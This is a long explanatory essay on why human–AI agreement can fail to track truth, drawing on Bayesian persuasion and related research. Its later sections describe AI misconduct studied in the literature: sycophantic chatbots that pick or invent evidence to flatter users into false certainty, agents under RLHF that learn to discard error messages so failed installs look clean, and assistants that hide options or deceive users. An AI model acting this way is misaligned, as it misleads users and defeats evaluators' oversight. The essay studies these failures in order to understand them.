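*Collaborative Prediction* gives a guarantee that holds for any prior, however the evidence fits together. Bayesians who talk until they agree end up about as accurate as the best linear function of everything either of them knows, which is a formula that gives each fact a fixed weight and adds up the results. In the two-coin example, no such formula beats always predicting 50%, so the guarantee doesn't help. More generally, agreement captures what each side's evidence contributes separately but may miss what it contributes only in combination. For example, no fixed weight suits the fact that the patient takes a particular drug, because its significance depends on her genes.

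The same paper extends the result from Bayesians to models that learn from outcomes. The extension requires that whenever a model with access to both parties' evidence can predict better than a constant guess, a model with access to only one party's evidence can too, even if only slightly. This condition is strictly weaker than rectangle substitutes, but the two-coin example still fails it.

### Agreement on a verdict

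People often compare conclusions without stating probabilities, and matching conclusions can hide large differences in how likely they think a claim is. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) studies people who see the same AI credibility rating and then judge a claim one after another. If the rating is at least as reliable as each person's own evidence, the rational choice is to repeat the rating.

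Suppose the rating is right 80% of the time and each person's own evidence is right 70% of the time. Someone whose evidence supports the rating is 90% confident in it, and someone whose evidence contradicts it is still 63% confident in it, so both give the same verdict as the rating. A hundred identical verdicts are then right 80% of the time, the same as the rating alone. If the errors in the hundred people's own evidence were independent, pooling that evidence would almost certainly have given the right answer.

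Agreeing on an action has the same weakness. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* constructs games in which agents would earn nearly the maximum payoff if they used all their information. But one action looks slightly better to everyone from the start, so they agree on it without learning what the others know. For two agents, the payoff that agreement guarantees shrinks as the square root of a measure of the game's complexity grows.

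### Agreement between a person and an AI

The table compares four situations by expected Brier score, where lower is better. The tests are 90% reliable, and the two outcomes start out equally likely.

| What the two parties know | Do they agree before talking? | Score alone | Score after exchanging estimates | Score after exchanging evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result of the same test | Always | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
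| Separate tests with independent errors | In 82% of cases | 0.09 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| A shared third coin and a private bit each | Always | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| One private coin each | Always | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

In the first row, agreement is perfectly accurate when judged against the pooled belief, but neither party gains anything from the other. In the last two rows, collaboration could remove all the error, but agreement removes none of it. A doctor consults an AI largely because it knows things she does not. If what it knows matters only in combination with what she knows, their agreement is least informative when working together could help most. One exception is separate tests, which are worth combining and can be combined just by exchanging estimates.

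In both the first and third rows, the parties always say 10% or 90%, always agree, and are right nine times in ten. An evaluator with a complete record of their estimates and the true outcomes therefore could not distinguish a pair with nothing left to share from a pair who could have known the answer for certain.

*Multi-Agent Screening* (2026), which studies groups of AI agents, warns that agents built on similar models make the same mistakes. It also proves that an evaluator who doesn't know the outcomes cannot establish the agents' accuracy from their outputs alone. If the agents' joint verdict depends only on the material they were given, the same outputs are compatible with any accuracy from 0 to 100%.

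### Exchanging evidence instead of conclusions

A defender of the agreement criterion can reply that the parties should exchange evidence as well as conclusions. If Alice says "heads", Bob knows the answer. If the doctor mentions which drug her patient takes, the AI can tell her whether it is dangerous. In their analysis of prediction markets, Kong and Schoenebeck similarly assume that traders announce the evidence they are using along with their probabilities. They note that with two coins, a probability alone would reveal nothing.

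This is a good reply for evidence that is easy to state. But Frongillo and colleagues observe that two experts would need years to share everything they had ever learned. Collina, Gupta and colleagues add that some evidence, such as a doctor's impression of a patient or the data behind a model's prediction, is hard to put into a form the other side could use.

So the parties have to choose what to share, and they may not know what matters. Alice and Bob know that their two coins together determine the answer, but a doctor who has never heard of the interaction between the gene and the drug has no reason to mention the prescription, although an AI that knows about it could ask. Incentives can also discourage sharing, even if nobody lies. Kong and Schoenebeck show that in a market that pays traders for improving the forecast, a trader with complementary evidence does best to withhold it until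 the others have revealed theirs.

The reply also means that an evaluator has to check which evidence the two parties shared. Two Bayesians with a common prior who have shared all their evidence will always agree, so an evaluator who knows they have shared it learns nothing more from their agreement. The evaluator also can't tell from matching estimates which evidence they shared.

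## How a sender can steer a rational receiver who shares its beliefs

Two parties can share all their evidence and still know little, because one of them chose which evidence to gather. A drug company decides which trials to run, and an AI agent decides which files to open and which tests to run before it reports to its user. Kamenica and Gentzkow calculate how much influence this choice gives the party who makes it, the sender. In their model, the sender can often steer the receiver even though she knows what he is doing and why, reasons perfectly, and ends up with the same beliefs as he does.

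### The model

The sender and the receiver start from a common prior, and the receiver knows which signal the sender chose. She reads the message, updates her beliefs, and takes the action that is best for her given her posterior. By assumption, she breaks ties in the sender's favor. The sender cannot pay her, threaten her, or change the message once the signal has produced it.

Bayes' rule limits the sender in one way. Averaged over all the messages the signal might produce, the receiver's posterior has to equal her prior. If one message makes her more confident that a defendant is guilty, another must make her less confident. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only limit, so some signal exists for every collection of posteriors with the right average. If the sender wants her to hold the posterior μ with overall probability τ, he has the signal send a particular message in each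 state ω with probability

μ(ω)τ / μ₀(ω),

where μ₀(ω) is the prior probability of that state. The sender can therefore start by choosing how to spread the receiver's beliefs around her prior, and work out the tests and messages afterwards.

### The prosecutor and the judge

In the leading example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both initially put that probability at 0.3. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, and the law requires him to report the full result.

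Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and clears the other 40. An incriminating result then puts the probability of guilt at 0.5, just enough to convict, and a clearing result puts it at 0. These probabilities still average to the prior, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The judge convicts 60 people, although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

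No investigation can produce more than 60 convictions. The judge convicts only when guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so at least half of the people she convicts must be guilty, and only 30 people are guilty.

| Investigation | Convictions per 100 | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts | Judge's expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 | 0.21 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 60 | 30 | 70 | 0.15 |
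| Full disclosure | 30 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The prosecutor's investigation makes the judge's beliefs more accurate, but her verdicts are right no more often than before. She used to acquit 30 guilty people, and now she convicts 30 innocent people instead.

### The concave closure

Any sender can find its best signal by plotting its payoff against the receiver's posterior. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 when the posterior is below 0.5 and 1 when it is 0.5 or higher. Each message in a two-message signal leads to a posterior, which gives a point on the graph. The sender's expected payoff is the height of the straight line between these two points at the prior.

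A string stretched tightly over the top of the graph would follow what Kamenica and Gentzkow call the concave closure. Its height at the prior is the highest expected payoff that any signal can give the sender. In the prosecutor's case, the string rises in a straight line from 0 at a posterior of 0 to 1 at a posterior of 0.5, so its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6.

If the graph is convex, like a bowl, the string runs straight from one end to the other, and the sender does best to disclose everything. If the graph is concave, like a dome, the string lies along it, and he does best to disclose nothing. Many graphs are neither, but Kamenica and Gentzkow show that when the receiver has a finite number of actions, the sender can almost always gain if there is any news he would want her to have. The judge acquits by default, so the prosecutor loses nothing when some results make her surer that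 a defendant is innocent, and this allows other results to raise her belief in his guilt to 0.5.

### What an evaluator would see

An evaluator who checked the beliefs in this courtroom would find nothing wrong. The prosecutor and the judge always see the same result and hold the same posterior. Neither has private evidence, so their shared posterior is also the pooled belief. The judge is well calibrated, since half of the defendants she puts at 0.5 are guilty and none of those she puts at 0 are. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, notes that receivers in the model are well calibrated in general. The investigation has improved the judge's Brier score, and nobody has told her anything false. The evaluator can see that the prosecutor has steered her only by asking what other investigations he could have run.

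If the sender already knows the state, its beliefs can differ from the receiver's even after the signal. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) models a misaligned AI as a sender who knows the state and a human as a receiver who knows only the prior. If such an AI used the prosecutor's signal, it would know which of the 60 incriminated defendants were innocent, while the human would assign each a 0.5 probability of guilt. An evaluator who could read the AI's beliefs would find that they differed from the human's by 0.5 in 60% of cases.

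An AI that ran only the weak test would show no gap between its beliefs and the receiver's. An AI therefore fails the agreement criterion if it withholds an answer it knows, but not if it deliberately avoided learning the answer. A developer who penalized disagreement would give the AI a reason to avoid finding things out.

### Three rewards for an AI

Developers can choose what an AI's training rewards and use the convexity rule to predict how a reward will affect what the AI discloses. The calculations here apply Kamenica and Gentzkow's rule to AI, which their paper does not discuss. The calculations concern a yes-or-no question on which the AI and the human share a prior of 0.3 and see the same evidence. The human's posterior is μ, and the reward falls with squared distance.

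| What the reward favours | Expected reward at posterior μ | Shape | Silence | The prosecutor's signal | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human belief near 0.5 | −(μ − 0.5)² | Concave | −0.04 | −0.10 | −0.25 |
| A human belief near the truth | −μ(1 − μ) | Convex | −0.21 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Agreement between the two posteriors | 0 | Flat | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A sender rewarded for keeping the human's belief near a fixed target does best by staying silent. The expected penalty is the squared distance from the prior to the target, plus the variance of the human's posterior, and any informative message adds variance. This is true even if the target is complete certainty of guilt. A message that could raise the human's belief must also risk lowering it, and under squared distance the expected loss outweighs the expected gain. The prosecutor's case differs because his payoff depends on the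 verdict, which changes abruptly when the belief in guilt reaches 0.5.

Rewarding closeness to the truth favours full disclosure. But a developer must eventually find out the truth to give this reward, and one of the main attractions of the agreement criterion was that it didn't require this.

Rewarding agreement gives the AI no reason to prefer one test over another, because two parties with the same prior and the same evidence agree whatever the evidence is. If running a test has any downside for the AI, its best choice is to run none. An AI that already knows the answer is an exception. Its belief is true, so rewarding agreement with that belief is the same as rewarding accuracy.

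In practice, an AI might have several rewards. Suppose it earns a bonus b whenever the judge convicts and loses an amount equal to her Brier score. On average, it then earns 0.3b with full disclosure and 0.6b − 0.15 with the prosecutor's signal. Full disclosure earns it more only if b is below 0.5, so a reward for accuracy prevents steering only if it is large enough relative to the AI's other rewards.

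Adding an accuracy reward to a sender's payoff makes that payoff more convex. *The comparative statics of persuasion* (Curello and Sinander, 2022) studies how such a change affects what the sender reveals. On a yes-or-no question, where there are only two possible states, the sender reveals at least as much as before. When the state can take many values, the sender will not switch to a strictly less informative signal, but it may reveal different information instead of more. Ruling that out requires a demanding condition on the shape of the original payoff.

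Steering can also be useful when the sender is rewarded for the receiver's success. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed persuasion as a method of alignment in *Efficient Model-agnostic Alignment via Bayesian Persuasion*. They trained a small language model to choose which piece of guidance to send to a larger one to improve the larger model's answers. With GPT-2 as the small model, the larger models improved by an average of 16.1% on mathematics and 13.7% on writing code.

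### When closer preferences mean less information

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender may reveal either more or less to a receiver whose preferences are closer to his own.

The prosecutor might reveal less if the judge had a lower standard of proof. If she convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least 0.9, his best investigation incriminates the 30 guilty people and about 3 innocent ones. Her expected Brier score is 0.03, and about 97% of her verdicts are correct. If she lowers her standard to 0.5, her preferences move closer to the prosecutor's, since he would like her to convict everyone, but her Brier score worsens to 0.15. At a standard of 0.3, she would convict everyone on the prior alone, so he would have no reason to investigate. In general, for a standard t of at least 0.3, her Brier score is 0.3(1 − t).

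The prosecutor needs to reveal only enough to get the verdict he wants, so he can reveal less to a more sympathetic judge. A user may therefore learn little from an AI even if they want similar things.

Closer preferences have the opposite effect in a lobbying example. A politician wants to set a policy at the level that is best for society, ω. A lobbyist wants it at αω + (1 − α)ω*, where ω* is a fixed level that suits his industry and α is how strongly his wishes depend on the facts. He chooses what study to fund, and the politician sees the results. The lobbyist does best to fund a study that fully reveals ω if α is above 1/2, and to fund no study if α is below 1/2. How extreme ω* is does not affect his choice, because its effect on his expected payoff is the same whatever the study is designed to find.

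Independent evidence can also make a sender reveal more. Suppose the judge will see a clue of her own that is right 60% of the time. The clue alone would not change her verdict, because even if it pointed to guilt, it would raise her belief in guilt only from 0.3 to 0.39. But if the prosecutor keeps his original investigation, she will acquit half of the people it incriminates, so he will get 30 convictions instead of 60.

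The prosecutor does better with a stricter investigation, in which an incriminating result raises the probability of guilt to 0.6. A clue pointing to innocence then lowers the judge's estimate only to 0.5, so she still convicts. She convicts 50 people, of whom 20 are innocent, and 80% of her verdicts are correct, compared with 70% before. The clue never changes her verdict, but she benefits from it because it leads the prosecutor to choose a stricter investigation. A user who can check an AI's advice even roughly may benefit in the same way, if the AI takes the check into account.

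### Different priors

When the two parties have different priors, the sender has another way to gain. In an example from Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (2016), a politician wants a bureaucrat to work as hard as possible on a new project. The project's benefit may be 1, 1.5 or 2, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects.

| Benefit of the project | Politician's prior | Bureaucrat's prior |
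|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 40% |
| 2 | 5% | 50% |

The politician expects a benefit of 1.1 and the bureaucrat expects 1.7. The politician doesn't want the bureaucrat to learn the true benefit, because she thinks his effort would then fall to 1.1 on average. Instead, she runs a pilot study that reveals only whether the benefit is exactly 1.5. If it is, his effort falls to 1.5. If it isn't, he knows the benefit is either 1 or 2, and his effort rises to about 1.83. She thinks the study is 90% likely to rule out 1.5, so she expects an average effort of 1.8. He thinks this is only 60% likely, so he expects his average effort to stay at 1.7.

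With a common prior, the politician could not gain from any study, because effort is proportional to belief. Alonso and Câmara prove that when priors differ, a sender can nearly always gain from some study. Their proof assumes that the state has at least three possible values, that the receiver's action depends only on the value he expects, and that the sender's payoff changes smoothly with that action and isn't flat at the receiver's starting point.

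Having different priors does not give the sender any new ways to move the receiver's beliefs. If both understand the test, anyone who knows the two priors and the sender's posterior can calculate the receiver's posterior without knowing which test the sender ran. The difference does change how likely the sender thinks each result is, and she can choose a test whose favourable results seem more likely to her than to him.

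In this example, the agreement criterion does detect the steering. After the favourable result, the politician expects a benefit of about 1.06 and the bureaucrat expects 1.83, so the gap between them has grown from 0.6 to 0.78. Full disclosure would have closed it. When priors differ, a reward for agreement therefore depends on what the sender discloses, and it favours disclosing everything. But the parties can lose this advantage by first adopting a common prior, as the agents do in Nayebi's procedure, because any test they both see then leaves them in agreement, however little it reveals.

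Alonso and Câmara also show that a sender with a different prior behaves exactly like one who shares the receiver's prior but gives some states more weight in its payoff. So an observer who sees only which signal an AI chooses cannot tell whether the AI's beliefs or its goals differ from the human's.

### Whether an AI can commit

The prosecutor's plan works because the judge can rely on him to run the investigation he announced and report the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that institutions often secure such commitments. US prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, medical journals require researchers to register trials in advance, and schools publish their grading policies. The next table shows what happens in the same courtroom if the prosecutor has different powers.

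| What the prosecutor can do | Convictions per 100 | Judge's expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the investigation publicly, and report the full result | 60 | 0.15 |
| Choose the investigation publicly, and hide results but not fake them | 60 | 0.15 |
| Know the truth from the start, and either prove it or stay silent | 30 | 0 |
| Know the truth from the start, and say anything | 0 | 0.21 |

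The second row follows from a general result of Kamenica and Gentzkow. Letting the sender conceal results makes no difference if the receiver knows which signal he chose and can verify what he reports, because she is suspicious of anything he leaves out.

The third row is verifiable disclosure, in which the prosecutor proves guilt whenever he can. The judge concludes that a defendant is innocent whenever the prosecutor stays silent, so she always learns the truth. The fourth row is cheap talk, in which the prosecutor can send any message without penalty and nobody can check it. He would call every defendant guilty, so the judge ignores him.

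The comparison shows that the prosecutor gets his extra 30 convictions by controlling what he finds out. An AI agent that decides which files to read has the same kind of control. An AI does not have it if it has already read a file, its user knows this, and it can only make statements the user can verify.

Researchers disagree about whether AI systems can commit to a signal. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) argues that they cannot, because a language model gives its advice after seeing the relevant information and nobody outside can verify the policy it follows. The paper therefore treats the advice as cheap talk. But a model answers many people, and users can learn its habits from its record, as *Emergent Alignment via Competition* assumes. This argument for commitment is reasonable when a stable product gives similar advice many times, but weaker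 when the developer often updates the model or users rarely learn how its advice turned out.

*Credible Persuasion (2022)* studies a sender who cannot commit to a test but may still be able to steer a receiver who sees how often each message is sent overall. The sender can secretly change which cases get which message, as long as the totals stay the same. The prosecutor would gain nothing by doing this, because he cares only about the number of convictions, so his signal remains credible. A prosecutor who wanted to protect certain guilty people could clear them and incriminate innocent people in their place without changing the totals.

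*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) considers senders who can leave out some of their findings. A sender who always prefers the receiver's belief to be higher can count on his full commitment payoff only if his best signal never leaves her with a belief he would want to change by disclosing more. The prosecutor's signal meets this condition, because further evidence would not move the judge when her belief is 0, and he already has his conviction when it is 0.5. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) shows that a sender who commits to payments, and randomizes them privately, can do as well as one who commits to a disclosure rule.

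Even where the sender cannot commit, the model is useful as an upper limit on the sender's gain. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication gives a sender a larger gain from a rational receiver. But other forms can leave the receiver less well informed. Under cheap talk, for example, the prosecutor gains nothing, yet the judge's beliefs are less accurate than when the prosecutor can commit.

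### Language models as senders

Cheap talk can convey some information if the sender's and receiver's interests partly coincide. In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model, the state is a number between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to estimate it correctly, but the sender wants her estimate to be too high by a fixed amount, b. The sender would inflate exact numbers if she believed them, but she can believe vaguer statements.

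With b = 0.12, the sender can credibly reveal only whether the state is above or below 0.26. The receiver then guesses the middle of the reported range, which is 0.13 or 0.63. A sender who sees a state of exactly 0.26 wants her to guess 0.38, which is halfway between those two guesses, so he has no reason to misreport. With b = 0.01, he can credibly distinguish up to seven ranges. If the sender could commit to a signal, his expected loss would be b² plus the receiver's expected squared error, so he would do best to disclose everything.

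Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play the sender in this game. Most of the messages were precise, typically stating the true number plus the model's bias. It made little difference whether the instructions emphasized honesty or payoff. A receiver who has learned this pattern can subtract the bias to recover the true number, but one who takes the message at face value overestimates by b, even though she agrees perfectly with what the model said.

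When the researchers told the models how many ranges the theory predicts, the four reasoning models stated a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four almost never did. But the models had nothing to gain from being vague, because the receiver was a statistical procedure fitted to each model's own messages, and a sender loses least against such a receiver by revealing everything. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment does not show what these models would do if being vague benefited them.

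In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had language models argue for controversial claims and measured how far another model's position moved on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. The best sender, DeepSeek-R1, moved its audience by an average of 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 points over three rounds. Using reinforcement learning to reward a small model for successful persuasion increased its average effect over three rounds from 0.21 to 0.38 points.

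These results show that training can make a model more persuasive, but they are weaker evidence that models design signals as the theory describes. The senders did not commit to a rule, and the audience models probably did not update like Bayesians. If a Bayesian with a correct prior reported her expected position rounded to the nearest point, no signal could raise her average report by more than one point. But a different audience model, Mistral-7B, moved by an average of 1.48 points after a single message from DeepSeek-R1.

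*Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) stayed closer to the original theory. It used language models to play the prosecutor and the judge in ordinary language, with the prosecutor's commitment built into the game, and reproduced the classic results.

A sender who uses ordinary language can also influence beliefs by how it words the evidence. *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) adds such framing to the standard model and finds that small shifts in belief can bring the sender large gains. Suppose the prosecutor's wording raises the judge's starting belief from 0.30 to 0.35, although the true rate of guilt is still 30%. He can then use an investigation that incriminates 7 in 13 of the innocent defendants, and she will convict about 68 people in every 100. Only 62% of her verdicts will be correct, compared with 70% if she acquitted everyone. A signal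 alone could not have made her verdicts less accurate than acquitting everyone, because a rational judge who knows the true rate of guilt can always ignore the signal.

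## Other ways to reach agreement without tracking the truth

The receiver in Bayesian persuasion knows how the sender chooses its messages, but people who use AI systems often lack that kind of knowledge. They may misjudge how an AI chooses its replies, or see only part of what it did. They may also depend on it for what they see, for an account of its plans, or for an interpretation of evidence that everyone already has. Researchers have modeled each of these situations formally, and each model describes another way a person can agree with an AI, or approve of its work, while believing something false.

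### A user who mistakes flattery for evidence

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) examines how a sycophantic chatbot could make its user certain of an outlandish belief, as seems to have happened to some real users.

Their model concerns a yes-or-no question, such as whether a vaccine is safe or dangerous, and a user who starts out thinking each answer is 50% likely. In each round, she says "safe" or "dangerous", choosing "dangerous" with a probability equal to her current belief that the vaccine is dangerous. The bot privately looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth 60% of the time, and makes a claim about one of them. She then updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

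When the bot replies impartially, it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it accurately. When it replies sycophantically, it makes whichever claim, true or false, would most raise her confidence in the opinion she just voiced. The share of sycophantic replies is π. The bot does not aim to convince her of anything in particular, and it doesn't need to know the answer. Chandra and colleagues cite 2025 measurements of π between 50% and 70% for leading models.

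Suppose the vaccine is safe, and the user wrongly takes the bot to be impartial. Each report of danger multiplies her odds that the vaccine is dangerous by 1.5, and each report of safety divides them by 1.5. Twelve more reports of danger than of safety will therefore make her more than 99% confident that the vaccine is dangerous.

An impartial bot rarely produces such an imbalance, because 60% of its reports point to safety. A sycophantic bot's reports depend on what she already believes. If she puts the probability of danger at p, the bot reports danger with probability

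πp + 0.4(1 − π).

With π at 0.6, this is more than half whenever p is above about 0.57. A single report of danger moves her from 0.5 to 0.6, after which the next report is more likely than not to move her further from the truth.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of eleven values of π. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became 99% confident of the falsehood. Spirals almost never happened with an impartial bot, but they were already significantly more common when π was 0.1. When π was 1, half of the conversations spiraled, because the bot's replies carried no information about the truth and the direction of the user's beliefs depended on her own early remarks. A bot that made up evidence at random, regardless of her opinions, caused fewer spirals at every value of π. Much of the harm therefore comes from the feedback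 loop between her opinions and the bot's replies.

Limiting the bot to true statements reduces the number of spirals but does not eliminate them. Even though the vaccine is safe, at least one of the two pieces of evidence points to danger in 64% of rounds. A truthful bot that always flatters can therefore support a false opinion 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an impartial bot. In the model, if the conversation continued without limit, about 15% of trusting users would eventually become more than 99% confident in the falsehood with the truthful flatterer, compared with under 1% with an impartial bot.

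In another set of simulations, the user knows how a sycophantic bot picks its flattering replies but not how often it gives them (π). She first considers every value of π equally likely, then learns about π and the vaccine together. If the reports keep matching her opinions, she infers that the bot is flattering her, gives its reports less weight, and on average stays near 50%. The table shows when spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial bot.

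| What sycophantic replies contain | User who trusts the bot | User who suspects sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Anything, true or false | From π = 0.1, rising to half of conversations at π = 1 | From π = 0.1 to π = 0.5 |
| Only true facts, chosen to please | From π = 0.1, but less often than with false claims | From π = 0.2 upwards |

A suspicious user can detect a very sycophantic bot that invents evidence. One that selects only true facts is harder to detect, and it misled suspicious users more often. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selected facts leave fewer statistical traces than fabricated ones.

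Suspicion still protects the user well. If a Bayesian starts at 50% and has the right prior over how the bot behaves, she becomes 99% confident of a falsehood in at most 1 of every 99 conversations. This limit applies to the average over all values of π, so some bots can exceed it if others fall below it. The "ideal Bayesians" of the paper's title are therefore at serious risk only if they assume something false about the bot. The effect on informed users is smaller and resembles the prosecutor's gain from a judge who knows his signal. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a small increase would harm many people if a billion use chatbots.

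An evaluator who checked only for agreement would find nothing wrong with a highly sycophantic bot, because its replies nearly always support the user's stated opinion. Checking each statement for accuracy would also miss the sycophancy if the bot selected true facts that favor that opinion.

### An evaluator who sees only the log

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and developers train the AI towards the kind they prefer. Earlier theory assumed that people could see everything the AI had done. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) dropped this assumption. By then, chatbots had begun to browse the web and run software out of their users' sight.

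In their model, an evaluator sees only some observations, forms a belief about what produced them, and tends to prefer the output with the higher expected value under that belief. Training on her choices therefore maximizes how good the AI's work looks to her, J_obs, and not its true value, J. The two are related by

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻,

where E⁺ is the average amount by which she overestimates the AI's work and E⁻ is the average amount by which she underestimates it.

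Suppose the behaviour that looks best to her is not the best behaviour. Compared with the best behaviour, it has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger, which means that E⁺ is higher, E⁻ is lower, or both. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when the AI looks better and she overestimates it more, and overjustification when the AI does worse work but she underestimates it less. If the same events always lead to the same observations, RLHF that settles on the wrong behaviour must produce at least one of these.

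In one of their examples, an agent has to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips, and the evaluator sees only the terminal log. A failed installation normally leaves an error message in the log, but the agent can add an instruction to its command to discard error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, either the agent never tried to install it, or it tried, failed and hid the error.

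Suppose the evaluator scores a skipped installation 0 and a failed one −5, and thinks there is a 10% chance that an empty log hides a failure. The agent then gets −5 for a visible error but −0.5 for an empty log. It learns in training to hide its errors, and the evaluator scores every hidden failure 4.5 points too high. In Lang and colleagues' simulations, the agent stopped hiding errors when the evaluator was suspicious enough or the penalty for hiding was large enough, and the thresholds matched their calculations exactly.

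Too much suspicion can also cause trouble. Some programs install without printing anything, and an evaluator may take the empty log to mean that the agent skipped the job. The agent then learns to print a long report that she would rather not read, which is called overjustification. Her belief is now accurate and matches the agent's, but she would have been better off if the agent had installed the program quietly, even though she would still have doubted that it did the job.

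Deceptive inflation leaves a gap between the human evaluator's belief and the agent's, because the agent has seen an error that the evaluator has not. An evaluator who could read the agent's beliefs would detect the gap, but RLHF uses only the evaluator's approval.

Developers can partly correct for this if they know what the evaluator infers from each observation. Lang and colleagues tested this on four small examples. Ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while a version that modelled the evaluator's beliefs found it in three, once by luck. But even if developers model her beliefs perfectly, different goals can lead her to give the same feedback. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the agent had arranged to discard errors, so developers can learn from her choices only how much she values the two cases on average.

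As in the sycophancy model, the problem arises when the person doesn't know the AI's rule. If the evaluator reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaved, her errors would cancel out on average, and J_obs would equal J.

### An assistant that controls what the user sees

Hiding a failed installation helps an agent seeking approval, but not one that shares the user's goals. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) returns to the CUDA example to make this point, then shows that even an assistant that shares the user's goals may have reason to hide other things from her.

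Assistance games generalize cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a human and an AI work towards a reward that only the human knows. Both can see the whole state of the world in the earlier model, but Emmons and colleagues let each see only part of it.

In their new CUDA example, logging is switched off and the installation works half the time. The user can run an experiment that gains her 1 if CUDA works and loses her 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running it would lose her 0.5 on average, so her best choice is not to run it. If the assistant switches logging on, she can see whether the installation worked and run the experiment only if it did, which gains her 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore reveals its failures. Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that an assistant never has to obscure anything if the human already sees everything it sees.

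An assistant interferes with a user's observations if it takes an action that gives her less information than another action with the same effect on the world. It may have a reason to do this when it knows something she doesn't. Suppose she asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA. There are six, but only two are compatible with her other software, and she can't tell which. If she picks at random, she will succeed one time in three. The assistant knows which two are compatible but can only tell her by removing versions from the list. If it removes the four incompatible ones, she always succeeds.

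A user who assumes the shortened list is complete will believe that the four missing versions are unavailable, which the assistant knows is false. An evaluator who tested whether the user and the assistant agree about which versions are available would therefore fail the assistant, even though it did exactly what the user needed.

But a user who knows the assistant's policy can infer from the same list that every version on it is compatible, which she could not have learned from the full list. So Emmons and colleagues distinguish single actions that interfere from whole policies that do. They prove that a human and an assistant can always achieve the best possible result without a policy that interferes, though the human may have to interpret what she sees in unnatural ways. They speak of interference instead of deception because a user who knows the policy remains well calibrated.

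An assistant with free and unlimited messaging has no need to hide anything from an ideal user, because it can say which versions work. In practice, reading messages takes time and people misunderstand them, so Emmons and colleagues expect the incentive to hide information to persist even when an assistant can write to its user.

An assistant may also have an incentive to deceive the user in order to learn what she wants. Suppose it needs to find out whether she prefers computers with fast graphics chips or fast CPUs, but only computers with fast CPUs are available. Her choice between two of these won't reveal this preference, so the assistant might disguise one as a graphics machine and see which she picks. This helps it serve her later but gives her a false belief now. The incentive disappears if she can state her preferences and the assistant can tell her what it knows.

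A user's own mistakes can provide a third reason. Suppose she must choose between two settings for a command, where the worse one is worth 0 and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. She could learn which setting is better and by how much from a manual, but only which is better from a short summary. Emmons and colleagues assume that people choose more reliably when more is at stake. If the better setting seems to be worth d more, she picks it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). With the summary, she expects a difference of 4, chooses correctly 98% of the time, and earns 3.93 on average. With the manual, she chooses correctly 99.9% of the time when the difference is 7 but only 73% of the time when it is 1, and earns 3.86 on average. The interference here consists of giving her a good summary, so the definition covers a lot of ordinary helpfulness as well as concealment.

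In another simulation, a user chose among five products, and she and the assistant each knew different things about the products' quality. The assistant's best strategy was to hide more products when it knew more that the user didn't. When she chose almost at random, its best strategy was to hide four of the five, leaving her only the one it favoured to choose.

### An AI that edits the user's picture of it

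An AI could also try to change the user's beliefs about the AI itself. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) studies robots that explain their plans to people. A person has a mental model of what the robot can do and what each action requires and achieves. If a plan is the best one in the robot's model but not in hers, it will puzzle her. In model reconciliation, an explanation is a set of edits to her model that makes the robot's plan the best one there too. The robot looks for a small set, because a complete list of the differences could be long.

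Their example is a robot called Fetch, which must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. When asked to carry a block across a room, it picks up the block, tucks in its arm, moves, and puts the block down. The user doesn't understand why it tucks in its arm. Adding one fact to the user's model of the robot, that moving requires a tucked arm, is enough to explain the plan.

The two now agree about the plan but not about the robot, because the user still doesn't know that Fetch has to lower its torso to move, or that tucking in the arm does this automatically. If she later learned only the first fact, the plan would puzzle her again, because she would expect a separate action for lowering the torso. A slightly longer explanation that included both facts would make sense to her whatever else she learned about the robot.

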